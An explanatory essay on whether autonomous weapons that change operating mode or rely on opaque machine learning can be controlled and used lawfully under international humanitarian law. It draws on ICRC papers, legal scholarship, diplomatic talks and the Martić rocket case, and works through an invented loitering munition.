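# Weapons that change mode or cannot be understood: can they be controlled and lawfully used?

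## Autonomous weapons, operating modes and the rules of war

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. A person launches it or switches it on, but what it hits, and when and where, then depends on what its sensors detect. Mines fit this definition, and states agreed on rules for naval mines that explode on contact as early as 1907. Newer examples include missile defences on ships and around bases, systems that protect tanks from incoming projectiles, and loitering weapons, which are a cross between a missile and a drone. Some loitering weapons search an area for enemy radars.

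The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants governments to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC, campaign groups and several scholars argue that people may be unable to control some of these weapons and so unable to use them lawfully. Others answer that testing, limits on use and existing law are enough.

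### From activation to strike

Every autonomous weapon uses sensors to measure something in its surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or a radio signal. It compares the reading with a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that it treats as a target, and strikes if the two match. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, bases its definition on this process, and many states define autonomous weapons in much the same way.

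An anti-personnel mine is one of the simplest examples of the loop. Its sensor is a pressure plate and its target profile is a minimum weight. Anyone or anything heavy enough sets off the explosive by pressing on the plate, so the mine can't distinguish a farmer from a soldier.

A ship's close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that serves as a last defence against missiles, has far more parts than a mine but works on the same principle. Its sensors detect an incoming object. Software then checks whether the object's movement matches a profile, defined by ranges of speed and trajectory, and if it does, the gun fires. Unlike a mine, the gun usually has a crew member watching it who can cancel or suspend the engagement.

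Neither machine needs artificial intelligence. Most autonomous weapons in service in 2019 ran on simple rules that programmers had written in advance, according to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical report on human control. A crude weapon can therefore be highly autonomous in its targeting. Even a very sophisticated drone falls outside the definition if it flies itself to a target that a person has chosen, because only its navigation is autonomous. So does software that recommends targets to a person who then decides.

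These exclusions make a large difference to the numbers. The 2019 report cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, published in 2017, which found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Only 49 of them met the ICRC's definition. Another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the decision to attack to a human operator. (The survey was not exhaustive, and it predates most of the current investment in AI and drone swarms, so it is a poor guide to the number today.)

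In practice, the user of an autonomous weapon knows less at launch than the user of other weapons. Someone who fires an ordinary guided missile, for example, has chosen a specific target, place and time. The user of an autonomous weapon has accepted a target profile and an area of ground, sea or sky, but does not know which object will match the profile or exactly when.

Armed forces have mostly used such weapons in settings where this ignorance does limited harm. According to the ICRC's position paper, the weapons typically attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, while an operator supervises in real time. Many of them cannot move. Mines are the main exception. Armies laid them with far fewer restrictions, civilians suffered as a result, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

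### Operating modes

An operating mode is a setting that fixes which tasks the weapon does itself and which a person does. In one mode, for example, an air defence battery's software detects and tracks an incoming object, then waits for an operator to approve the shot. In another, the battery fires at any object that fits its target profile unless the operator stops it. The radar and missiles are the same in both modes, and someone looking at the battery from outside could not tell which mode it was in.

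A mode change is a switch from one operating mode to another, made by either the operator or the system. For example, if rockets start to arrive faster than the operator can approve shots one by one, the operator can switch the battery from the first mode to the second. The operator then vetoes shots instead of authorising them.

The ICRC's 2019 report uses terms from robotics to describe how people and machines can divide the work. Under direct control, a person operates every function. Under shared control, the machine handles some functions and the person handles others, as with an armed drone whose autopilot flies while the operator chooses and attacks the targets. Under supervisory control, the machine does the whole task while the person watches, ready to intervene. A supervisor who lacks up-to-date information about the situation, enough time or a working means of intervention can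 do little more than watch.

The word "autonomous" therefore often describes a mode rather than a whole weapon. Some loitering weapons have an autonomous mode in which they attack radars that match a stored radio signature; with that mode off, the same weapon may not count as autonomous. Sentry guns also vary in this way. By 2019 some countries had installed guns at borders and perimeters that could pick out a human target but needed a person's authorisation to fire, and manufacturers had offered versions that could attack without it. According to the 2019 report, a software upgrade might be enough to turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

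### Opaque systems

A programmer with the close-in gun's source code can work out that it fired because the object's speed and trajectory fell inside the ranges. An opaque system, often called a black box, is one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

The usual example is image recognition by a neural network, a type of software that learns from examples. Developers give the network many labeled pictures of vehicles, and training adjusts its internal values until its outputs match the labels. The network can then classify new pictures. But nobody wrote a rule for what a tank looks like, so when the network classifies a shape in a field as a tank, there is no rule to look up that would explain why.

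Machine learning systems vary in how opaque they are. Some store what they have learned in a structure that a user can query, although there may be too much information for the user to make sense of. Systems that keep learning after deployment are the most opaque. Most civilian developers stop training before deployment, because mixing the two stages leads to more errors. A weapon that kept learning in the field might work differently by the end of a mission, so a user who understood it at launch might no longer understand it.

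### Predictability and reliability

The ICRC's 2019 report distinguishes between "predictable" and "reliable", which people who argue about these weapons often use interchangeably. The difference matters a good deal for the law.

Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended. Engineers usually state it as a failure rate under given conditions. Predictability concerns what the user can know in advance. In the narrow sense, a system is predictable if the user can know how it will carry out its task. In the broad sense, it is predictable if the user can know what will result from using it in a particular place at a particular time.

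The report again uses the mine as its example. A well-made anti-personnel mine is very reliable, since it goes off whenever enough weight presses on it. It is also predictable in the narrow sense, because its whole mechanism can be described in one sentence. In the broad sense it is very unpredictable, because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it or when. An anti-radar loitering weapon can combine the same properties. It may detect the right radar signature every time and attack nothing else, but its user still does not know which radar it will hit or whether there is a house next to it.

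Broad predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. The close-in gun's crew also cannot say which object will trigger it, but if the ship is far out at sea with no civilian aircraft about, they can say that almost anything approaching at that speed and on that course will be a missile. Near a busy airport, they could be much less sure of this, even with the same gun and software. The report therefore considers the environment and the complexity of the task alongside the technical design.

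An opaque system can be highly reliable. An image classifier might label 990 out of 1,000 test pictures correctly, which may be better than a tired human would manage, yet no one can say which features of the pictures led to its right or wrong answers. By contrast, an old mine with a corroded detonator might fail one time in five, even though any engineer could sketch its mechanism.

A good test score does not fully make up for a lack of understanding. The 99 per cent score describes the classifier's performance on the 1,000 test pictures. If those all show vehicles in a desert and the weapon is used in a snow-covered town, a user who doesn't know what the classifier relies on has little basis for estimating how accurate it will be there.

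The ICRC considers all autonomous weapons unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger them, and says that machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. Limits on area, duration and type of task reduce the first kind by leaving fewer things that could trigger a strike. The report expresses less hope that these limits can deal with the second.

### The rules of war

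International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its general rules do not mention autonomous weapons, but in 2019 governments reaffirmed that IHL applies to them. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction. Parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank will usually meet this test by its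 nature. A hotel may meet it while troops are sleeping there but no longer meet it once they have left, which is a problem for a weapon with a fixed target profile. People's status can change even faster, since a soldier who surrenders is immediately protected from attack.

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) covers harm to civilians that an attacker does not intend but can expect. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. The legal test is what the attacker could reasonably foresee when deciding to attack, though the number of people killed may be evidence of bad judgement.

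Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and give advance warning to civilians the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, the attack must stop. "Feasible" means practically possible under the conditions at the time, including military conditions. The ICRC's position paper stresses that people hold these duties and cannot hand the legal judgement over to a machine process.

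The rules on attacks also apply to purely defensive weapons. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in ...", so an air defence battery beside a town is subject to the same rules as a bomber.

Article 51(4) forbids three kinds of indiscriminate attack: those not directed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, and those using a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Unlike the duty to take precautions, this ban does not depend on what is feasible, and the ICRC (2020) calls it absolute. It applies to each attack in its particular circumstances. The position paper gives the example of a weapon set to strike a certain type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier. Activating it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected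 to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon could be used lawfully elsewhere.

The other ban applies to the weapon itself, however carefully its owner plans to use it. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in its normal or expected use, its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. This wording closely follows the second and third kinds of attack in Article 51(4), but the ICRC relies on customary law for the ban on the weapon itself. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes customary Rule 71 as covering "weapons which are by nature indiscriminate".

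States are supposed to catch such weapons early through legal review. Article 36 requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

As a treaty, the Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, of which there were 175 by June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Most of the rules still apply to these countries as customary law, which comes from the general practice of states and does not depend on ratification. The ICRC's *List of customary rules of international humanitarian law* (2005) includes distinction (Rules 1 to 10), the ban on indiscriminate attacks (11 to 13), proportionality (14), precautions in attack (15 to 21)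 and a rule on weapons (71).

That list has no heading for legal review. This does not settle whether customary law requires it, because the study behind the list did not set out to test every treaty rule for customary status. Still, the ICRC's position paper also describes the review as an obligation of states party to the Protocol, while calling it important for all states. It is therefore clear that a state outside the Protocol may not use an indiscriminate weapon, but much less clear that it must check beforehand whether it has one.

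Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks take place in the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus, so one determined government can hold up any result.

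## The argument and the legal standard it rests on

The argument that some autonomous weapons are beyond control, and therefore beyond lawful use, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person may launch an attack only if they can foresee its effects well enough to direct it at a military objective and to limit those effects as IHL requires.
2. To foresee the effects of an autonomous weapon, a person must sufficiently understand how it works and which mode it will be in when it strikes.
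3. Some weapons deny people this understanding, because they are opaque or because they change mode in ways that users cannot anticipate.
4. Therefore, nobody can lawfully use these weapons.

Suppose a commander agrees to place the air defence battery near an airport because an operator must approve each shot and could recognise an airliner. If the software can switch itself to the mode in which it fires unless the operator stops it, and the commander does not know this, the battery may fire without the approval on which the commander's decision depended.

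The argument depends heavily on what "sufficiently" means in the second premise. If it means following every step from input to output, the premise is false, since a soldier doesn't need to understand metallurgy to fire a rifle lawfully. The premise is hard to deny if it only requires knowing what the weapon is likely to hit under the conditions at hand, but then fewer weapons fall under the third premise.

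### Strong and weak forms

In the strong form of the argument, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and no state may use it at all. In the weak form, using it is unlawful in some circumstances, such as over a town, but may be lawful in others, such as over empty sea.

The strong form of the argument is difficult to establish. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons as evidence that control over a weapon's effects is an old idea in the law of war. The Court found nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with that law because nobody can contain their destructive force in space or time, but it did not conclude that using them would break the law in every circumstance.

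The word "impossible" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody could understand the weapon. For example, if a weapon goes on learning after launch, nobody can know at launch what it will learn. It can also mean that someone could understand the weapon but its users do not, perhaps because the manufacturer keeps the software secret or because the crew had two days of training. Better documents or longer training might solve that problem, so this practical impossibility usually supports only the weak form.

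Even if prediction is impossible in principle, that does not always support the strong form either. Suppose nobody can predict what a learning weapon will do, but it has only enough fuel to cover a few square kilometres of sea, and the only other vessels in that area are enemy warships. Its user knows there are no unlawful targets within its reach, even without knowing which ship it will strike or when.

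### Earlier versions of the argument

Campaigners first made the argument as a demand for "meaningful human control". Hua traces the phrase to a 2013 paper on the United Kingdom's policy by Article 36, a British campaign organisation named after the treaty article on legal review. It is not a term from IHL. Some people who use it want it to be a separate legal principle, while others, including Hua, treat it as a guide to designing and using weapons in compliance with existing rules.

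Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the phrase in more detail in a briefing paper for a CCW expert meeting in April 2016. Hua draws on their paper to list what control involves: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information about the intended outcome and the context, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and the ability to hold someone legally responsible. The requirement that the technology be predictable and transparent already contains the premise about understanding.

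Roff and Moyes also wanted a person to make a legal judgement about each attack, so a weapon could not move from one attack to the next by itself. They feared that commanders who only made decisions at a higher level would know less and less about the place and time of each strike, until they could predict almost nothing about the outcome. This worry would apply even to a weapon whose software everyone understood, because it is more about the commander's distance from each strike than about the weapon's opacity.

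Schwarz makes a moral version of the argument in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She starts from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if a machine works faster than its makers can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. She argues that people can take moral responsibility for a killing only if they know enough about what they are doing and make the decision themselves. She describes three obstacles to this. People tend to trust computers uncritically, especially under time pressure. They do not know what data the system learned from or why it selected a particular target. Some systems also finish an engagement within seconds, which leaves no time to think.

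Schwarz doubts that people can keep morally meaningful control under these conditions. She accepts that training and experience might help, but points out that frequent software updates can leave an operator with an outdated understanding of the system. She also applies her criticism to software that recommends a target and waits for someone to click, although the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes such software.

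Schwarz's conclusion does not settle the legal question. An operator who approves without reflection a strike on a tank in an empty field may have failed morally in her sense, but the strike is probably lawful.

### The ICRC's legal reasoning

The ICRC's position paper argues from the law itself, starting with the question of when an attack begins. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon or when the weapon selects something to strike, and about whether several strikes are one attack or many. The ICRC considers each strike on something the weapon selects to be a separate attack that began when a person activated the weapon. IHL leaves legal judgements to people, and after activation the weapon can operate without a person. Similarly, several rules in the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines apply when soldiers lay a mine rather than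 when it explodes.

When activating the weapon, the user must therefore make sure that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers the strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The user must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee, such as civilians using a road again once the shelling stops.

How hard this is depends on the target. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine with one meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off the submarine weapon. But fleeing civilians may well be driving trucks of the same shape, so the user of the truck weapon would need to know in advance that no civilians will drive such trucks through the area.

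The proportionality judgement must cover every possible strike as well, but a user may sometimes count the military advantage of a wider operation. The ICRC's example is a group of loitering weapons that strike radars as part of an assault on the enemy's air defences. If the strikes are not part of a wider operation, the user must weigh each one separately.

A weapon's speed also does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions. If a weapon fires too quickly for anyone to intervene, and the attacker could feasibly have used a slower one that allowed intervention, the ICRC thinks the law may require the slower one.

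People can assess every possible strike only if there are few of them, so the ICRC proposes limits on where, when and against what people use these weapons. The ICRC also concludes that a user who cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output has no basis for this assessment, and it calls using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing". A weapon whose design causes this problem is indiscriminate by nature. If the problem arises only in particular circumstances, using the weapon in those circumstances is an indiscriminate attack.

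What the ICRC expects a user to understand is less than the phrase "black box" might suggest. It wants them to know:

- what the sensors measure and how darkness or bad weather affects them
- what the target profile is
- what effects the weapon could have in the place where they plan to use it
- how it might malfunction, and how it reacts to tampering or deception.

The paper compares this with guided bombs. An attacker ought to know whether a bomb uses GPS or a laser, since the enemy can defeat GPS guidance with false signals and a laser with smoke. The attacker does not need to understand the circuits. Elsewhere, the paper's standard for knowing a weapon's effects is "a reasonable degree of certainty", which is also well short of a guarantee.

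The ICRC's claims about machine learning are more ambitious, and their scope is less clear. It is mainly concerned with weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun. It also includes complex swarms, whose members may together do things that nobody planned, so a commander could predict their performance only as a range of probabilities. The paper concludes that "such" machine learning weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature. But it later lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely to be unpredictable, without saying whether they must keep learning in the field.

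The reasoning is strong for weapons that keep learning in the field. In a statement to the GGE, the ICRC (2019) said that a user's assessment would become invalid as soon as the weapon was deployed, because the system would no longer be in the form the user had assessed. But this does not apply to a neural network whose training ended before deployment. Such a network is still opaque, and the ICRC also objects that nobody can verify its performance through testing, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The point about probabilities is also weaker than it looks, since artillery crews work with probabilities too.

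The position paper's reasoning extends easily to mode changes, though the paper does not treat them as a separate problem. If a weapon can change its own mode, its user must assess the strikes possible in each mode it might enter. Suppose the battery's software switches modes whenever more than four rockets arrive within ten seconds. A commander can plan for both modes only if they know this rule, even though the rule is simple and the software is not opaque.

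### How much foresight the law demands

The relevant rules refer to the harm that an attacker may "expect" and to precautions that are "feasible", but give no numbers for either. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the Yugoslavia tribunal was hardly more specific. Hua quotes the committee as calling the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute".

In its 2019 statement, the ICRC said that IHL generally demands a high level of certainty. It gave the example of the rule that an attacker in doubt about someone's status must treat that person as a civilian. But it admitted it was hard to say exactly where unpredictability or unreliability becomes unlawful, and it asked governments what levels of predictability and reliability they thought the law required. The lack of a clear answer was one of its reasons for wanting agreed limits. The 2025 position paper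 does not propose a number either.

The closest thing to a worked example is the prosecution of Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb territory in Croatia, whose forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb on 2 and 3 May 1995. The attacks killed seven people and injured about 200. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Martić in June 2007, and its trial judgment describes the weapon in detail.

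The Orkan was an unguided rocket with a maximum range of 50 kilometres. Each of the rockets that hit Zagreb carried 288 small bombs, each with 420 steel pellets. The bombs from one rocket spread over about two hectares. The rocket's error grew with distance, and at maximum range it could miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction. Martić's forces fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away, so the error was near its maximum.

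A crew aiming at a ministry building in Zagreb could expect the pellets to cover two hectares somewhere within a radius of 1,000 metres, an area of about 314 hectares, most of it full of civilians. The judges found that the rocket could not hit specific targets at that range. They considered it irrelevant whether there were military targets in the city and called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon.

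It is unclear whether this was a finding about the weapon or about its use. The judges' reasons fit the weak form better, although the label "indiscriminate weapon" suggests the strong form. They relied on the firing range "in this specific instance" as well as the rocket's characteristics, and they referred to its effects in densely populated areas. They also noted that its main military purpose was to hit soldiers and armoured vehicles. These reasons do not rule out firing the same rocket at a tank formation in open country. The judges did not say how much error would have been acceptable.

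The case supports the first premise, because it shows that judges will convict someone for using a weapon whose effects he could not limit. It gives little support to the second, because the Orkan was not opaque. Its crew could look up how inaccurate it was, and nobody had to explain why a particular rocket drifted left, since the size of the typical error was enough.

For an opaque weapon, the equivalent figure would be how often it strikes the wrong thing under conditions like those of the planned attack. A user who lacks this figure knows less about their weapon than Martić's forces knew about theirs. A trustworthy figure puts the user in much the same position as an artillery crew with a firing table, although it is disputed whether knowing a weapon's results can replace knowing how it produces them.

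### Is there a duty to understand a weapon?

Governments argued directly about the second premise in early September 2026, when the GGE discussed a draft set of elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic, unofficial transcript of one of these meetings, so paraphrasing the statements is safer than quoting them.

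The United States objected to a draft paragraph about understanding a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Its delegate said there should be no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, because IHL contains no such rule. Israel wanted to remove the word "anticipate" from a different paragraph, which would prohibit using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects. In Israel's view, attackers must make reasonable efforts to assess the expected civilian harm using the information available to them, but the law does not also require that they be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. Unexpected things often happen in battle, and Israel argued that nobody could comply with a rule that did not allow for this.

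Pakistan gave the most detailed argument for the other side. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate started from another draft paragraph, under which people must determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that using it will comply with IHL. The delegate argued that people can only anticipate those effects if the weapon is predictable, and that their judgement is of little use unless the weapon is also reliable, meaning that it performs consistently. Investigators, in turn, can only hold someone to account if they can trace and explain what happened. Brazil said that predictability and reliability follow directly from the need to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. The ICRC called these ideas bridges to compliance with the law.

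The American objection is correct as a reading of Additional Protocol I, since no article says that attackers must understand their weapons. But an attacker cannot take the precautions in Article 57 without some knowledge of what the weapon does. The duty to understand a weapon is therefore part of other duties, and extends only as far as they require.

The United States seems to accept this much. It proposed alternative wording that states should, as appropriate, use testing to ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects, and can use it in compliance with the rules on attacks. This wording is weaker than the draft because "should" does not create an obligation, but it still connects understanding with lawful use.

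Israel's objection is harder to answer. The proportionality rule depends on the harm an attacker expects, and an attacker who has no idea what will happen does not literally expect anything. But it would be strange if ignorance made an attack lawful. An attacker who chose a weapon they did not understand when they could have used one they did can hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution. If no other weapon was available, this reply is much weaker, and critics have to rely on the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which applies regardless of what precautions are feasible.

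States agreed more on how predictable and explainable systems should be. Turkey said that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, including one that people operate. France said that complete explainability may not always be possible or necessary. Both wanted the text to include wording such as "adequate" predictability, and Israel proposed "sufficiently predictable and reliable". India was willing to work with predictability and reliability but had reservations about explainability and traceability, which it said are not IHL terms and have no common interpretation.

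Given this dispute, the second premise holds only in a weaker form. Critics who argue that a weapon is unlawful because it is opaque must identify a judgement that the law requires, such as whether a strike might hit a bus, and show that the opacity prevents the weapon's user from making that judgement.

### Autonomy and empty battlefields

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American scholars of military law, argue in "Out of the Loop" (2013) that autonomy does not make a weapon unlawful in itself. Even a weapon that could not distinguish civilians from soldiers would have lawful uses, they say, because some battlefields contain no civilians. An army could use it in a remote part of a desert, or a navy on the high seas. Critics would therefore have to object to particular attacks rather than to the weapon.

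As a point about autonomy, this does not conflict with the argument, which is about weapons that people can't understand. People can understand many autonomous weapons. For example, the close-in gun on a ship is autonomous, but the crew has a good idea of what will make it fire.

The disagreement is about the strong form. On Schmitt and Thurnher's approach, a weapon is not indiscriminate by nature if there is one realistic setting where it can be used lawfully. The ICRC says people must be able to use the weapon lawfully in all of its normal or expected circumstances. A weapon might be harmless to civilians in a desert, while in a city nobody can predict what it will attack. If an army buys it to patrol cities, the weapon passes the first test and fails the second. The ICRC's test seems more useful to an army deciding what to buy, since it concerns what the army will do with the weapon. But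 it makes the result depend on the army's plans, so the same weapon could pass if the army bought it only for the desert.

The desert example also requires the user to understand the weapon well enough to know that it will stay in the empty area. If the weapon has a mode in which it follows a moving target, and the user does not know how far it will go, the absence of civilians at the launch site does little to show that it will not reach any. A fuel limit or a hard boundary in the navigation software could provide that assurance, as long as the opaque part of the system cannot override it.

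### Human soldiers are opaque too

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to the standard of an idealised soldier, which real soldiers do not meet. Real soldiers act out of fear, anger and exhaustion. They often can't say why they fired, or they unknowingly make up an explanation afterwards. Commanders cannot inspect a soldier's brain any more than they can read a neural network, yet nobody concludes that sending soldiers into battle is unlawful.

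Schwarz accepts part of this. She cites Lucy Suchman, who studies how people interact with machines, for the point that people cannot observe each other's intentions and have to infer them. But Schwarz thinks people also do this with machines, with much less justification. Her example is an order to kill that puts people with darker skin at greater risk. An operator who receives the order from a commander may know enough about the commander's background and biases to challenge it, but has no comparable knowledge when the same bias is hidden in a system's training data.

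This reply works best for people who have served together for a long time. An operator may know almost nothing about an officer from an allied army who joined the headquarters last week, but still knows a lot about people in general and can usually ask the officer a question.

There is also a legal difference that does not depend on who is easier to understand. Soldiers have duties of their own under IHL. If an enemy fighter surrenders after the commander has given the order to attack, the soldier must hold fire and may face prosecution for failing to do so. A commander who sends a soldier therefore sends someone else who has to apply the law on the spot. With an autonomous weapon, all the legal judgement may come from the people who activated it, so they need to know more in advance. (Software also repeats its mistakes. A thousand soldiers will misjudge things in many different ways, while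 a thousand copies of a program may all make the same error on the same day.)

Heller's comparison still rules out demanding complete explanation or certainty. The law allows commanders to rely on soldiers whose decisions they cannot fully predict or explain, so it would be odd to require more of a weapon's software. But the comparison does not show that the same amount of uncertainty is acceptable for soldiers and software.

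### Weapons that learn

Hua makes a bolder objection in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*. She accepts that a weapon that learns in the field may be unpredictable, and that its supervisor may be unable to spot a mistake before it happens, but she denies that this makes the weapon unlawful. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians. She argues that if a learning weapon could spare more civilians without human control than with it, insisting on control would defeat the purpose of the rule.

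Her main evidence that this might happen is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It found strong moves that human players had not considered. Hua imagines a weapon that plans a strike on target X, which would cause ten civilian casualties. A human supervisor overrides it and picks target Y, because Y looks more clearly lawful, and the outcome is worse. (As printed, the example has Y causing fewer than ten casualties, which would make the override the right decision. The argument needs Y to cause more.)

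This leads Hua to reject Roff and Moyes's demand for human judgement before each attack. She also rejects a milder proposal by the legal scholar Peter Margulies, under which a weapon would request human review in risky settings, such as cities, and people could override it at any time. She prefers a test by another legal scholar, Alan Schuller, under which the weapon's compliance with IHL must be reasonably predictable. If it is, nobody needs to approve or supervise the strikes. Schuller does not require near-certainty, which he thinks is unattainable, but he thinks a standard lower than reasonable predictability would encourage people to blame computers for violations. Only the aspects of the weapon's performance that matter for IHL have to be predictable, so its exact flight path, for example, might not have to be.

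Hua adds two requirements. Where feasible, developers should make compliance as likely as they can, with reasonable predictability as the minimum. They should also test the weapon with many different operators, because people can make the outcome less predictable by trusting a machine that is obviously failing or overruling one that is right.

The comparison with Go is not very convincing. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself without hurting anyone. A weapon cannot practise telling a fleeing family from a retreating platoon in this way. Hua acknowledges that she is discussing future weapons. When she wrote, deep learning in targeting systems only assisted human operators, and she accepted that preparing a system for every eventuality might require impossibly large amounts of data.

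Hua denies that a person must be able to intervene or that people need to follow a weapon's reasoning, but she keeps the argument's requirement of foresight. A learning weapon fails her test if nobody can reasonably predict that it will comply with the law. The ICRC thinks that weapons that keep learning after deployment will always fail this requirement. Hua thinks that some could pass, but only if someone shows in advance that the weapon will still comply after it has changed itself in the field.

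## Listing the modes and what triggers each change

To judge a weapon that changes mode, a lawyer or engineer needs to know which modes it has and what triggers each change. They can start with the manual, but it may cover only the modes a crew can select. The software may contain others for when a signal is lost or a sensor fails.

The assessor therefore starts by writing down, for each setting, who looks for targets, who selects one, who approves the strike and who can still call it off. Two settings with different names can count as one mode if the answers are the same, and a single setting counts as two modes if its answers change with the circumstances.

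The assessor then examines the possible changes between modes. A weapon with three modes has six, because each mode could lead to either of the other two, and a weapon with five modes has twenty. The assessor asks what prevents each change, including those the designers consider impossible, and which mode the weapon starts in after a power failure. For each change that can happen, the assessor records what triggers it, who decides, whether the user can foresee it and whether someone can lock it out before launch.

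### An invented loitering munition

The software of real weapons is mostly secret, so the example from here on is an invented loitering munition, a small propeller-driven drone with a camera, a radio link and an explosive charge. Its target profile covers armoured vehicles, which the drone recognises with a neural network whose training ended before delivery. Before launch, the crew set its mission parameters, such as a search area two kilometres square and a flying time of 40 minutes.

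The invented munition has three modes. In remote mode, a person watches the video, picks a target and confirms the strike. In lock-on mode, the munition pursues the target a person picked, even if that person can no longer see the video. In search mode, it flies over the search area and strikes any object that matches the target profile.

If the radio link drops, the munition switches to lock-on mode when someone has already picked a target, and to search mode otherwise.

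| Change | Trigger | Who decides | Can the user foresee it? | Can someone lock it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote to lock-on | Operator orders pursuit of a picked target | Operator | Yes | Yes, by a setting or an order |
| Remote to search | Operator orders a search | Operator | Yes | Yes, by a setting or an order |
| Remote to lock-on | Link drops after someone has picked a target | Designers, through a rule in the software | The rule, but not the moment | Only if the designers offer another response |
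| Remote to search | Link drops before anyone has picked a target | Designers, through a rule in the software | The rule, but not the moment | Only if the designers offer another response |
| Lock-on or search to remote | Operator takes over while the link works | Operator | Yes | Yes, but this would remove a safeguard |

The crew may do the same things at launch in the third and fourth cases, which differ in whether someone clicked on a vehicle before the signal was lost.

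The table has no row from lock-on to search, and an assessor should ask why. Suppose the link is down and the chosen vehicle drives into a barn. The lost-link rule doesn't settle whether the munition still has a target. If the software treats the target as lost, the munition might start searching and could then strike a vehicle the crew didn't choose. Assume that the designers of this invented munition anticipated the problem and made it fly to a preset point and crash there instead. For a real weapon, the assessor would want to see a test of that behavior.

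### Which mode makes it an autonomous weapon

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on who or what selects the target. In remote mode, a person does. In lock-on mode, the munition flies and tracks by itself, but a person picked the vehicle it is tracking. The software selects the target only in search mode, so the invented munition is an autonomous weapon only in that mode.

American terminology classifies lock-on mode in much the same way. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has already selected. Such a weapon may still acquire, track and identify potential targets by itself. The verb "select" is also central to the definitions quoted by Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection by autonomous weapons.

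The distinction between lock-on mode and search mode is less clear when lock-on fails. If two similar trucks cross in front of the camera and the software starts following the wrong one, the munition will hit something that nobody picked. It would still be semi-autonomous under the Senate bill, because its designers did not intend it to switch targets. For people in the second truck, the effect would be almost the same as in search mode, so an assessor needs to know how often the software switches targets by mistake.

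The GGE moved away from describing autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do. On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, the chair explained for the record how to read paragraph 25, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description and that a system's design purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but adopted none of them.

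The invented munition's manufacturer might call it a remote-controlled weapon and describe search mode as a backup for bad radio conditions. On the chair's understanding, paragraph 25 still covers the munition because it can find, select and strike a target without a person.

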